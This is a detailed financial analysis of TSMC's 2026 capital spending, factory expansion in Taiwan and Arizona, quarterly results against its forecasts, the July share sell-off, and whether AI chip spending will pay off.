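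Building too much capacity would be expensive because depreciation continues even if the machines stand idle. According to TSMC, its factories and equipment had a book value of NT$3.95 trillion at the end of March, after depreciation. The 2026 budget is about half that amount, so TSMC is adding to its fixed costs very quickly.

If TSMC spent $50 billion of one year's budget on equipment and wrote it off over five years, about the period implied by Liu's remark on 3-nanometer machines, its costs would rise by $2.5 billion a quarter. The next table applies this rough estimate to the second-quarter 2026 results, assuming that TSMC's other manufacturing costs rise and fall with sales.

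| Case | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| Actual second quarter of 2026 | 67.7% |
| One year's new equipment stands idle | about 61% |
| One year's new equipment stands idle and revenue falls 25% | about 55% |
| Three years' new equipment stands idle and revenue falls 25% | about 38% |

One year of overbuilding would hurt TSMC but would not be a disaster. Even if revenue fell 25 percent, gross margin would be only slightly below the company's long-term target of 56 percent. Several years of overbuilding would be much worse. Having three years' worth of machines idle is an extreme case, since TSMC would stop ordering them well before then, but it explains why Wei worries about a budget TSMC can easily afford.

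In January, TSMC expected depreciation to rise by a high-teens percentage in 2026, mainly because of 2-nanometer production. In the second quarter, manufacturing depreciation was only 4.6 percent higher than a year earlier, so most of the increase from recent spending was probably still to come.

If demand for one node is lower than expected, TSMC can convert some machines to a newer node, as it has done with 5-nanometer equipment, and delay factories it has announced but not started. Neither option would help much if demand for all advanced chips fell at once.

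Wei expects demand to remain strong until 2029 or 2030, when most of the new capacity should be in use. But he said in July that he wasn't sure whether demand would dip before then. In January, when asked whether the chip industry could have several good years in a row, he said, "I do not know." TSMC has $126 billion in cash and securities, so it could manage a short dip, but a long one would leave it with far more factories than it needs.

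Building too few factories also causes problems, and TSMC's customers are already short of chips in 2026. TSMC loses some sales during a shortage, but most customers can't switch to another supplier for several years, so it keeps much of their business. TSMC therefore has reason to build more cautiously than its customers would like.

### Where the new factories are

TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction in October, according to 郑. Over the next several years, it plans to build 13 factories for leading-edge chips and advanced packaging in Taiwan, and five or six elsewhere. The table lists the main sites for which TSMC has named a technology.

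| Location | Technology | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan (several factories) | 2-nanometer | Began in late 2025, still expanding |
| Tainan, Taiwan | 3-nanometer | First half of 2027 |
| Tainan, Taiwan (another factory) | 3-nanometer | First half of 2028 |
| Arizona, second factory | 3-nanometer | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Japan, second factory | 3-nanometer | 2028 |
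| Dresden, Germany | Specialty processes for car and industrial chips | No date given |

TSMC starts each new node in Taiwan because its factory engineers need to work closely with the research teams there to find out why chips fail and adjust the process quickly. It takes the process overseas later. Its 3-nanometer node went into volume production in Taiwan in late 2022, almost five years before the planned start in Arizona.

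AI demand has changed TSMC's plans for its new Japanese factory. By January, TSMC had started construction, but it said then that the technology would depend on customers and the market. By April, it had chosen its 3-nanometer process. TSMC's first Japanese factory, in Kumamoto, makes specialty chips, so making 3-nanometer chips will be a large step for its operations there.

### The $265 billion plan for Arizona

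TSMC announced an additional $100 billion for Arizona in July, which raised its total planned investment there to $265 billion. The new money is for packaging plants and for factories making chips at 2 nanometers and below. Wei said it would probably pay for four or more plants, counting both kinds. That works out to an average of at most about $25 billion per plant.

The first Arizona factory has been in volume production since late 2024. By January 2026, TSMC had begun building the third and was applying for permits for a fourth and for its first packaging plant there. It had also bought a second large piece of land nearby. Wei said Arizona's output was by then almost equal in quality to Taiwan's, measured by yield or defects per wafer.

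TSMC has not set a completion date for its $265 billion investment in Arizona. When Mehdi Hosseini of Susquehanna asked whether the additional $100 billion would take three years or five, Wei said TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and on customers. The $265 billion is more than four times TSMC's budget for 2026. At $25 billion a year, it would take more than ten years to spend.

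The announcement is best treated as a statement of intent, in which only the factories under construction are firm. TSMC left the dates open, so it can slow down if AI demand weakens, which reduces the risk of overbuilding. It also means that the US government and American customers can't count on the full amount.

张 reports that in October Wei confirmed for the first time that TSMC was considering expanding to U.S. sites outside Arizona, including Texas, and had sent a team there.

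### How much the world will still depend on Taiwan

TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the advanced processors and other logic chips in AI servers, according to techsoda, and most of its most advanced production is in Taiwan. An earthquake, a power shortage or a conflict with China, which claims the island, could interrupt most of the world's supply of these chips.

Wei said in January that he worried about Taiwan's electricity supply before anyone else's, because TSMC needed enough power to expand without limits. In April, after trouble in the Middle East threatened fuel shipments, TSMC told investors that Taiwan's government had secured enough liquefied natural gas through at least May. TSMC expected no disruption in the near term, but its factories take three or four months to finish a wafer, longer than the few weeks of supply the government had guaranteed.

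The Arizona factories will reduce this dependence but not end it. TSMC has said about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nanometers and below will eventually be in Arizona. If nearly all the rest stays in Taiwan and TSMC keeps 90 percent of the market for AI server chips, Taiwan will still make about 63 percent of them. TSMC hasn't said when it will reach 30 percent, and it gave that figure before adding $100 billion to the plan, so Arizona's final share could be higher.

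The number of chips made in Taiwan will also keep growing. In July, Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs cited TSMC's plans to increase capacity for its 2-nanometer family by about 70 percent a year from 2026 to 2028, and TSMC has since expanded those plans. At that rate, capacity would almost triple in two years. Even if Arizona had 30 percent of that capacity by 2028, which is unlikely, Taiwan's 2-nanometer capacity would double.

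The main benefit of the Arizona factories for American customers is a second source of chips made with the same processes. If production in Taiwan stopped, a company whose design was already being made in Arizona could keep getting some chips without changing to Intel or Samsung. But it would still need packaging and memory, and Arizona could not supply all of TSMC's customers. The newest products would have the least protection, because TSMC starts production on their nodes in Taiwan.

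US policy probably influences these plans, though TSMC publicly emphasizes its customers' needs. In January, it listed tariffs among the risks to its business in 2026, but it didn't name them as a reason for building in Arizona. It said it chose overseas sites based on what customers needed and whether governments gave enough support. In July, it thanked the US federal, state and city governments when it announced the additional $100 billion, and Wei said TSMC received government support it didn't publicize.

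Lin said on the same call that the investment was important for securing TSMC's business in the United States. Customer demand and government pressure are hard to separate, since North American companies account for 78 percent of TSMC's revenue and may want local production partly because of US policy.

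## How TSMC's July forecasts turned out

TSMC did better than it had forecast in July. Its revenue for July to September 2026 was $46.72 billion, about $900 million above the top of the forecast range. The operating margin was also above its forecast range, while the gross margin was within its range. In October, TSMC raised its growth forecast for 2026 from slightly above 40 percent to about 44 percent, and its sales that month were the highest for any month in its history.

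### The third quarter compared with the forecast

TSMC published the forecasts below on July 16. 黃 (2026), in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*, gives the results from October 15.

| | July forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue (US$ billion) | 44.6–45.8 | 46.72 |
| Gross margin | 65–67% | 66.4% |
| Operating margin | 56–58% | 58.7% |

The exchange rate had almost no effect on these comparisons. TSMC had assumed NT$32 to the US dollar, and the average for the quarter was about NT$31.98.

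The middle of TSMC's forecast revenue range implied growth of 12 percent from the second quarter, but revenue grew 16.2 percent. TSMC credited strong demand for its advanced technologies, according to 张. But demand already exceeded supply in July, so extra orders alone could not have raised sales. TSMC must have shipped more wafers than planned, or more expensive ones. Its inventory fell from 87 days to 82 because it shipped more wafers. This suggests that many of the 2-nanometer wafers in its plants at the end of June had been sold by September.

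The operating margin beat its forecast mainly because TSMC spent less than expected on research, sales and administration. The midpoints of the two forecast margin ranges imply that these expenses would be 9 percent of revenue, or about $4.1 billion. The actual figure was 7.8 percent, or about $3.6 billion.

Net income was a record NT$763.06 billion, 68.7 percent more than a year earlier and 2.2 percent above the NT$746.3 billion that 16 analysts had expected on average, according to LSEG figures cited by 박. It rose only 8.0 percent from the second quarter, but that quarter included the one-time gain on Vanguard shares. Without that gain, earnings per share rose 17.7 percent, from NT$25.01 to NT$29.43, almost exactly as fast as revenue in New Taiwan dollars.

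Revenue rose 50.9 percent from a year earlier in New Taiwan dollars and 41.2 percent in US dollars. Nordqvist (2026), in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, attributes the gap to currency movements. Each US dollar of sales converted to about 7 percent more New Taiwan dollars than in the third quarter of 2025. Even the lower rate was well above the second quarter's 33.7 percent.

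### Where the growth came from

The 2-nanometer node rose from 3 to 8 percent of wafer revenue, and 3-nanometer from 30 to 33 percent. The 5-nanometer node fell from 33 to 28 percent, and 7-nanometer from 11 to 10 percent. If wafer revenue grew as fast as total revenue, 2-nanometer revenue roughly tripled in three months, 3-nanometer revenue rose 28 percent, and 5-nanometer revenue slipped slightly. The two newest nodes would then account for about nine-tenths of the increase in wafer revenue.

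TSMC's third-quarter gross margin was 1.3 percentage points lower than in the second quarter, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes to larger shipments of 2-nanometer chips. TSMC had warned of this in July, and the margin was slightly above the midpoint of its forecast.

HPC revenue grew 22 percent from the second quarter and reached 68 percent of the total, or about $31.8 billion. It accounted for between 80 and 90 percent of TSMC's $6.5 billion revenue increase. Growth was a little broader than in the second quarter, when all of it came from HPC. Phone revenue rose 10 percent to about $9.8 billion, probably helped by the autumn phone launches, and car chip revenue rose 23 percent. Consumer electronics revenue fell 12 percent, but it makes up only about 1 percent of the total.

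### The growth forecast for 2026

TSMC raised its full-year forecast three times in 2026 (黃, 2026, *台積電法說》全年營收成長上修至44%！AI需求、2奈米擴產與毛利率展望 8要點一次看*). The table converts each forecast into revenue, using TSMC's 2025 revenue of $122.4 billion.

| Date | Forecast growth in US dollars | Implied 2026 revenue (US$ billion) | Already earned (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Close to 30% | About 159 | 0 |
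| April | Above 30% | More than 159 | 35.9 |
| July | Slightly above 40% | A little over 171 | 76.1 |
| October | About 44% | About 176 | 122.8 |

The October forecast agrees with TSMC's quarterly figures. Revenue for the first three quarters was $35.90 billion, $40.20 billion and $46.72 billion, and the midpoint of the forecast for the fourth is $53.3 billion. These add up to $176.1 billion, 43.9 percent more than in 2025. Growth for the year would be 43.0 percent at the bottom of the fourth-quarter range and 44.7 percent at the top.

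By the end of September, TSMC had taken in slightly more than in all of 2025. Revenue had risen 35.9 percent in 2025, according to *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*, a summary of the January call, and it was growing faster in 2026.

TSMC's April forecast of growth "above 30 percent" now looks very low. Given what TSMC expected for the first half, growth of 30 percent required only about $84 billion in the second half. By October, TSMC expected $100 billion. The forecast was a minimum, but it gave investors little idea of how strong the second half would be.

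Analysts seem to have taken the July forecast almost literally. If third-quarter revenue had matched the midpoint of TSMC's forecast, growth of exactly 40 percent would have required about $50.1 billion in the fourth quarter. According to 张, analysts expected $50.35 billion before the October call. The midpoint of TSMC's new forecast was 6 percent higher than that.

### The fourth quarter and October's sales

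For October to December, TSMC forecast revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion, a gross margin of 65 to 67 percent and an operating margin of 56.5 to 58.5 percent, assuming an exchange rate of NT$31.8 to the US dollar. The midpoint of the revenue forecast is 14 percent above third-quarter revenue and 58 percent above revenue in the last quarter of 2025.

The table shows TSMC's monthly sales from July to October, the latest month available in early December, as reported by TSMC (2026), 黃 and 황 (2026), in *TSMC, 10월 매출 5869억 대만달러 '역대 최대'⋯전년比 59.7% 급증*.

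| Month of 2026 | Sales (NT$ billion) | Change from previous month | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 467.58 | +5.6% | +44.7% |
| August | 514.81 | +10.1% | +53.3% |
| September | 511.86 | –0.6% | +54.6% |
| October | 586.89 | +14.7% | +59.7% |

黃 calculates that TSMC's fourth-quarter forecast is worth NT$1,663 billion to NT$1,727 billion at the company's assumed exchange rate. After October, TSMC needed to average NT$538 billion to NT$570 billion a month in November and December to land in that range, which is 3 to 8 percent below October's sales. If both months matched October, the quarter's sales would be $55.4 billion, about $1 billion above the top of the forecast.

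But October sales can be unusually high. In 2025, sales fell 6.5 percent from October to November, according to insideHPC's *TSMC November Revenue up 25% YoY* (2025), and fell again in December, based on TSMC's quarterly total. October supplied 35.1 percent of that quarter's revenue. If it supplied the same share in 2026, revenue for the quarter would be about $52.5 billion, near the bottom of the range.

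The exchange rate may also make October look better than it was. EconoTimes' *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025* (2026) converts the month's sales to $17.81 billion, which implies a rate of almost NT$33 to the US dollar. At that average rate, three months like October would bring in $53.4 billion, almost exactly the midpoint. Taiwan News had converted October 2025's sales to $11.86 billion. By these two conversions, October's sales grew about 50 percent in US dollars, compared with 59.7 percent in Taiwan dollars.

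If the New Taiwan dollar were weak and the 2025 pattern repeated, revenue would be about $50.7 billion, below the forecast. That seems unlikely, because TSMC was rapidly increasing 2-nanometer production and already knew about the first two weeks of October when it made the forecast. Sales also exceeded this kind of estimate a year earlier. Taiwan News reported in November 2025 that TSMC's guidance implied monthly sales of NT$309 billion to NT$327 billion for the rest of the year, but they averaged NT$339 billion. October 2026's sales support the fourth-quarter forecast, but they are not strong evidence that TSMC will beat it.

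### How cautious TSMC's forecasts are

The next table compares TSMC's results in four quarters with the forecasts it gave at the start of each. TSMC published the first forecast in October 2025 and the second in January 2026 (TSMC, 2026). A minus sign means the result was below the top of the forecast range.

| Quarter | Revenue forecast (US$ billion) | Actual revenue (US$ billion) | Revenue above midpoint | Gross margin compared with top of range | Operating margin compared with top of range |
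|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 32.2–33.4 | 33.73 | 2.8% | +1.3 points | +3.0 points |
| Q1 2026 | 34.6–35.8 | 35.90 | 2.0% | +1.2 points | +2.1 points |
| Q2 2026 | 39.0–40.2 | 40.20 | 1.5% | +0.2 points | +1.8 points |
| Q3 2026 | 44.6–45.8 | 46.72 | 3.4% | –0.6 points | +0.7 points |

TSMC's revenue forecasts are consistently low, but only by a few percent. If fourth-quarter revenue exceeds the midpoint of the company's forecast by 1.5 to 3.4 percent, it will be $54.1 billion to $55.1 billion, and revenue for the year will grow by about 45 percent.

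The margin forecasts have become more accurate. Gross margin beat the top of its range by 2.0 points in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Motley Fool's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). That excess shrank or held roughly steady in each later quarter, until the margin landed inside the range. TSMC had probably raised its margin forecasts to reflect fuller plants and lower costs, and 2-nanometer production then made those forecasts harder to beat. The exchange rate doesn't explain the 2026 results, because TSMC's assumptions were within about 0.3 percent of the actual averages.

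Operating margin kept exceeding its forecast range because TSMC overestimated its expenses every time, by about 1 to 2 percent of revenue. It has partly corrected this in its fourth-quarter forecast, whose midpoints imply expenses of 8.5 percent of revenue, down from 9 percent in each of the three previous forecasts. If expenses stay at 7.8 percent and the gross margin is 66 percent, the operating margin will be about 58.2 percent, near the top of the range.

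TSMC's annual forecasts have been much further off. In October, it expected 2026 revenue to be about 11 percent higher than its January forecast had implied. Quarterly forecasts are easier because wafers take months to make, and many of the wafers TSMC will sell in a quarter are already in its plants when it publishes the forecast. For a full year, it also has to estimate how quickly it can expand a node, convert older equipment and bring new machines into use.

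TSMC also has reason to forecast cautiously. Investors would probably punish it more for missing a forecast than for setting one slightly too low, and a low forecast does not stop it from selling every wafer it can make.

### The forecast for AI accelerators through 2029

In January, TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid- to high-50s percentage a year, on average, from 2024 to 2029. Growth of 55 to 59 percent a year for five years would multiply that revenue by about 9 to 10.

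If accelerators brought in 18 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, or about $22 billion, and grew at the forecast rate for four more years, they would bring in $127 billion to $141 billion in 2029, both more than TSMC's entire revenue in 2025. TSMC itself didn't convert the forecast into dollars.

Wei indicated in July that growth was running ahead of this forecast, but he gave no new rate. When Laura Chen of Citigroup asked about it again in October, he said, "It probably will be higher," according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026). He also said that the accelerator forecast excludes server CPUs, a point he had left open in July. The CPUs that AI agents need would therefore add to TSMC's revenue without counting toward the forecast.

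If "higher" means annual growth of 62 percent instead of 57, accelerator revenue in 2029 would be about $18 billion greater, using the same 2025 starting point. The forecast is much harder to check than a quarterly one because TSMC doesn't report accelerator revenue each quarter.

### What TSMC said about 2027

TSMC's October revenue forecast extended only to the end of 2026. The company gave its first forecast for 2026 in January of that year, so it will probably give its first forecast for 2027 in January 2027.

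Wei said TSMC was planning cautiously for 2027. According to 张's transcript, Wei gave the same reasons as in July, component prices and economic uncertainty, but also called demand for advanced technologies extremely strong. He expected AI agents to keep raising demand. He also expected wider use of open-source models to make AI cheaper to adopt, which would require more advanced chips.

TSMC's caution is weak evidence that it expects a slowdown. After the July warning, TSMC's revenue for the next quarter exceeded its forecast. The company also planned to more than double its 2-nanometer capacity in 2027 and expected supply that year to be tighter than in 2026. Its warning applies mainly to phones, PCs and other consumer products.

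If TSMC's quarterly sales stayed at the $53.3 billion midpoint throughout 2027, its sales for the year would be $213 billion, 21 percent more than it expects for 2026. Matching 2026's growth of 44 percent would be much harder, requiring about $254 billion, or an average of $63 billion a quarter. Most of the additional wafers would have to come from plants and equipment TSMC already had or was installing by the end of 2026.

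## How investors reacted and why some doubt AI spending

TSMC's shares fell 7.3 percent in Taipei on July 17, 2026, the first trading day there after the company reported its record quarter. Investors worried mainly about whether cloud companies would keep buying AI chips at the same pace. Within days of the fall, analysts raised their forecasts for TSMC's revenue and profit. By November 10 the company had reported another record profit, but its share price was almost exactly the same as it had been after the July fall.

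### The share price in July

TSMC published June's sales on the afternoon of July 13 and began its results call at 2 p.m. on July 16, half an hour after the Taipei market closed. The closing prices on those two days therefore mostly reflect what investors expected.

| Taipei close | TSMC (NT$) | TSMC, change on the day | Taiex index, change on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9, the last session before the typhoon | 2,415 | – | – |
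| July 13 | 2,440 | +1.0% | +0.06% |
| July 16 | 2,470 | Slightly up | –0.01% |
| July 17 | 2,290 | –7.3% | –6.5% |

理財周刊's *台股13日由台積電領軍呈現強勢反彈格局* (2026) reports the July 9 price, and 三立新聞網's *收盤／台積電收紅25元！台股收漲25點 載板、矽晶圓亮燈撐盤* reports the rise on July 13. CNA's *台積電由黑翻紅 台股小跌6.61點* (2026) describes investors on July 16 waiting for the call. 林's *快訊／台股崩跌2953點、台積電大跌180元 雙刷史上單日最大跌勢* (2026) reports the fall on July 17.

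New York traders could respond first both times. On July 13 TSMC's US-listed shares slipped despite strong June sales, as investors cut their holdings of chip stocks, according to Briefing.com. On July 16 they fell more than 5 percent before the market opened, according to 券商中国's *台积电直线大跳水，刚刚发布，猛增超77%*, but closed only 2.3 percent lower. Constantin (2026) gives a drop of 4 percent, closer to the early trading, in *TSMC posted record $40 billion revenue. Its stock fell 4%*.

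TSMC held up better than most chipmakers that day. Semiconductor stocks in the S&P 500 fell 4.3 percent, according to CommBank's *Wall Street falls as chip weakness offsets solid earnings* (2026), while the whole index fell 0.51 percent and the Nasdaq Composite 1.47 percent. Chipmakers had grown from 8 percent of the S&P 500 to more than 20 percent in three or four years. A 4.3 percent fall in a fifth of the index takes about 0.9 percent off the total, so the other stocks must have risen about 0.4 percent on average. Bloomberg's *Chip Stocks Hit by AI Spending Worries After Rally* confirms that most shares in the index rose, so investors were selling chipmakers rather than American companies in general.

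The selling was much broader in Taipei the next day. The Taiex lost 2,953.71 points, its largest one-day drop in points, which Focus Taiwan's *Taiex suffers biggest single-day point drop in history* (2026) links to the sell-off in AI shares. 林 counts 135 stocks that fell by the daily limit of about 10 percent. ASE was among them, according to 卡優新聞網's *台股史詩級狂瀉近3千點 台積電遭血洗跌180元* (2026), even though its packaging business was growing quickly. Japanese shares fell 5.28 percent.

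Foreign investors sold a record NT$189 billion more in Taiwanese shares than they bought on July 17, their eleventh straight day of net selling. Small investors were buying. CNA's *台股重挫2953點寫多項紀錄 外資、自營商賣超登新高* (2026) reports record trading in "odd lots" of TSMC, meaning fewer than the usual 1,000 shares. A full lot cost about NT$2.3 million, or $71,000, so most households buy the stock in odd lots.

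TSMC's shares rebounded on July 20 while the rest of the market kept falling, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares extend losses but TSMC bounces back* (2026). They fell NT$70 on July 28. 三立新聞網's *台股收盤／台積電跌70元！台股崩跌2030點寫史上第3慘 晶片股全面倒地* attributes that day's sell-off to reports that China had begun making its own deep ultraviolet lithography machines, an older type than the EUV machines used to make the most advanced chips. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index of 30 large chipmakers fell 21 percent in July, its worst month since October 2008, according to Fortune (2026).

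### Why the shares fell on record results

A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so a record quarter raises the price only if investors had expected less. Chip stocks had already risen almost 70 percent in 2026 by mid-July. Before the results, foreign brokers had set target prices of NT$2,888 to NT$3,800 for TSMC, 17 to 54 percent above its July 16 close. 券商中国 also reports that the market generally expected TSMC to raise its growth forecast for the year.

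TSMC's third-quarter revenue forecast had a midpoint of $45.2 billion, above analysts' average estimate of $43.1 billion. If high expectations caused the fall, investors must have been hoping for more than analysts had forecast. 卡優新聞網 gives a similar explanation, adding that investors took profits and paid down borrowing once the call brought no further surprise. An unnamed investment executive similarly said in Semafor's *Markets sink on global selloff in chip stocks* (2026) that the AI trade was "being priced on perfection."

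CNA's *台積電重挫180元創史上最大跌點 市值跌破60兆* (2026) gives a second explanation for the fall, which is that TSMC's third-quarter gross margin forecast was below expectations. But 券商中国 found the forecast in line with analysts' expectations, as did Qasim and Tyagi. The forecast therefore wasn't much of a surprise, though investors may have disliked being reminded that 2-nanometer production would lower the margin.

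The larger capital budget surprised analysts, who had expected TSMC to spend $53.6 billion in 2026, according to Qasim and Tyagi. The midpoint of the new range was $62 billion. Some of the gap arose because the analysts' estimate was already below TSMC's April forecast of close to $56 billion.

Higher spending reduces free cash flow, which is the cash a business generates minus what it spends on factories and equipment. A company can return this cash to shareholders or save it. TSMC's free cash flow in the second quarter was NT$287 billion, or about $9 billion, so spending $8.4 billion more than expected over the year uses up nearly all of one quarter's free cash flow. TSMC's shareholders rely on growth more than most, because its 2026 dividend of NT$24 a share was only about 1 percent of the share price.

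TSMC's market value fell by about NT$4.7 trillion ($145 billion) on July 17. That is 17 times the unexpected spending, so the budget alone can't explain the drop. Investors would have had to expect TSMC to overspend by the same amount every year for 17 years and get nothing for it. TSMC had announced nothing new since the New York close a few hours earlier, when its shares were down only 2.3 percent. Most of the extra fall in Taipei probably came from the wider sell-off, and 卡優新聞網 also mentions worries about the conflict between the United States and Iran.

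Investors had also been treating the capital budget as a sign of TSMC's confidence in AI demand, so they had reason to welcome the increase. It was more persuasive than a remark on a call because TSMC was risking its own money. But it also meant shareholders had more to lose if TSMC was wrong about demand in 2028 and 2029.

### How analysts changed their estimates

Analysts became more optimistic about sales and less optimistic about cash. By July 21, according to Qasim and Tyagi, they had made these changes:

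| Estimate | Change after the results | New average |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | +3.4% | $45.4 billion |
| Revenue, full year 2026 | +4.1% | $171.6 billion |
| Earnings per share, full year 2026 | Raised | – |
| Capital expenditure | Raised | – |
| Free cash flow | Lowered | – |

They based the higher revenue on older leading-edge nodes. In the second quarter, 3-nanometer revenue was 4.2 percent above their estimates and 5-nanometer revenue was 6 percent above, while 2-nanometer revenue was about 51 percent below. The 2-nanometer shortfall was small in dollars because the node accounted for only 3 percent of wafer revenue.

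The new estimates were still too low. TSMC's third-quarter revenue of $46.72 billion was 2.9 percent above their average, and its October forecast implied revenue of about $176 billion for the year.

The revised estimates mostly cover 2026, so they are weak evidence for Qasim and Tyagi's view that analysts were increasingly confident AI demand would last. TSMC had little spare capacity and many of the year's wafers were already in its plants, so an analyst could raise the 2026 forecast while having serious doubts about 2028. Investors have to price in both years, which is one reason estimates can rise while the shares fall.

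### Whether AI can earn enough to pay for the chips

The main worry is that cloud companies are spending more on AI than they will earn from it. *Semis Get Crushed on China Competition Fears, Slowdown Angst* (Torres, 2026), a July 17 commentary for the broker Interactive Brokers, described fears that AI investment would pay off less than first expected. Fortune attributed July's volatility to concern that the spending would not continue.

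Nvidia's sales give a rough measure of how much buyers are spending. On November 17, it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, with about 93 percent from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its data center revenue was therefore about $108 billion for the quarter, or $431 billion at an annual rate. Total spending on AI data centers is higher because it includes buildings, power equipment and accelerators from other designers. It was also likely to keep growing, since cloud companies had raised their budgets for 2027, according to Morningstar.

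AI companies' revenue is much smaller. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest, had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Annualized revenue is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year. Both companies also have to pay staff and other costs from their revenue.

Because the chips last for several years, comparing $100 billion in revenue with $431 billion in spending overstates the gap. If the chips last five years, a year's purchases cost $86 billion for each year of use, which is less than the two companies' revenue. But if buyers spend $431 billion every year, by the fifth year they are using five years' worth of chips at once, and the annual cost reaches $431 billion. For these two companies alone to cover that, their revenue would have to grow about 44 percent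 a year for four years, and that would still leave electricity and other expenses to pay for.

Cloud companies can also help cover AI spending by selling AI services to other businesses and by using the chips to improve their own products, as one of them told Wei it does with its social media and software. This income is hard to separate from what the companies would have earned anyway, so investors can read the same accounts and disagree about whether the spending is paying off.

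The growth rate is demanding but not extreme by recent standards. Todd notes that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion only by the end of 2026. Continued growth in chip purchases is the harder condition, since they would rise by more than 50 percent a year if they match TSMC's forecast for accelerators. Unless AI revenue grows at a similar pace, buyers will have to spend more of their other income or borrow.

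How long the chips stay useful matters almost as much. If they last three years instead of five, the annual cost of each year's purchases rises from $86 billion to $144 billion. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that rents for Nvidia's older Hopper GPUs were still rising, which suggests a long working life. But a shortage keeps the price of old equipment high, and rents could fall quickly once new chips are plentiful.

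Cheaper models are another threat to AI revenue. Torres reports that competition from Moonshot, a Chinese AI startup, added to the selling on July 17. If customers can get similar answers for less, AI companies have to cut prices or lose business. In October, Wei thought cheaper AI would bring more users and require more chips. Both could happen at once, which would hurt the companies that bought the chips but help TSMC, at least until those companies cut their orders.

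Simon Chen, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called fears of an AI bubble exaggerated, according to 券商中国. He said demand was structural and supported by the cloud companies' large, real capital spending. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the orders are imaginary, but it doesn't address Torres's worry that the spending itself is a mistake.

Wei replied with a longer-term view, describing AI as a new industry that would affect cars, robots and everything else. He forecast strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but allowed for a dip. That makes his forecast easier to defend but less reassuring to investors than it seems. Chip stocks lost a fifth of their value in July even though TSMC's sales didn't fall, so even a short dip in demand could hurt shareholders.

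### Chip designers that finance their customers

On TSMC's July call, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research said that TSMC's direct customers were using their own capital to support AI demand, through loans and investments, and asked whether TSMC was considering doing the same. Wei said that TSMC had made no such arrangements "so far" and that its current way of working with customers was successful.

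Suppose a chip designer invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends $8 billion of it on the designer's accelerators (both figures are invented). The designer reports $8 billion in sales and orders more wafers from TSMC. The sales are real, and the AI company has working chips. But the sales are weak evidence that people want to pay for AI, because the money came from the designer.

Such deals do less harm if the AI company could have raised the money elsewhere, or if it soon earns enough to pay for its next chips itself. They are dangerous when many buyers depend on one seller's money. If the seller's profits fell, it would have less to invest, its customers would buy less, and its profits would fall further.

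Nvidia could afford to fund its own sales on a large scale, though its results don't settle how much such funding matters. Its net income in the quarter it reported in November was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua. Funding a tenth of its data-center sales would take about $11 billion a quarter, or about a sixth of that profit.

TSMC's accounts offer some reassurance about its direct customers. At the end of June, customers owed TSMC about 29 days' worth of sales, three days more than in March. A supplier that was quietly supporting its customers financially would usually let them pay much later. The figure doesn't show where Nvidia's customers get their money. If an AI company failed, TSMC would avoid the direct losses but still lose the future orders that the company's purchases had supported.

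### Chips waiting for power or buildings

Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan raised the possibility that chips would be ready before the data centers meant to house them. If a data center opens three months late, a whole quarter's deliveries for that site can sit unused. TSMC has already been paid by then, so its revenue is the same whether or not the chips are running.

The risk to TSMC comes later and can be larger than the original delay. Suppose cloud companies install 100,000 accelerators a quarter but buy 120,000 (again, invented figures). After a year they have 80,000 in storage. If they use those up over the next year, they need to buy only 80,000 a quarter, so orders fall by a third even though installations continue at the same rate.

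Wei answered that TSMC checks the progress of data centers itself. Those checks should reveal a large site that has fallen far behind, but they are less likely to reveal modest stockpiles spread across many warehouses, particularly if buyers are holding extra chips because they fear another shortage.

The rising rents that SemiAnalysis found are better evidence against widespread idle stock in early 2026. Deliberate hoarding is less likely when customers will pay more even for old accelerators, because a company with thousands in storage has a strong reason to get them running. But high rents don't rule out delays caused by a lack of electricity, which would leave fewer working chips and push rents up further.

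### Whether customers order more than they need

A customer that expects to receive only two-thirds of its order has a reason to order one and a half times what it needs. This costs the customer little unless TSMC requires a deposit. When supply improves, customers drop the extra orders, and a foundry that built factories to meet them is left with unused capacity.

The best support for this doubt is that Wei himself already treats his customers' combined requests as too high. Even modest padding would greatly shrink the shortage. If Robert Sanders' range of 30 to 50 percent above supply came from customers' requests, and a fifth of the amount requested was padding, true demand would be only 4 to 20 percent above supply.

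Padded orders affect TSMC's plans more than its reported sales, because TSMC earns revenue only on wafers it ships. The $40.2 billion in second-quarter revenue came from chips that customers had received and either paid for or owed money on. Some customers could have bought too many, but keeping the extra chips in storage would cost them money.

Nvidia reserves supply with deposits and non-cancellable orders, which make it expensive for a customer to exaggerate how much it needs. These commitments protect TSMC only while they last, which may not be long enough to cover factories that open years later.

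### What TSMC's sales can show

TSMC's revenue is good evidence that chip designers are buying more leading-edge chips and spending more on them overall, and it helps show which products are growing. It can't show whether anyone is making money by using the chips. If a cloud company buys $1 billion worth of accelerators, TSMC earns the same from its share of the work whether they later bring in $3 billion or nothing.

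Several years of growth in chip sales are some evidence that buyers are satisfied, since a buyer that lost money on Blackwell chips would presumably hesitate to buy Rubin. But the largest buyers can afford to keep spending for years without a return, and they may fear falling behind a competitor more than overspending.

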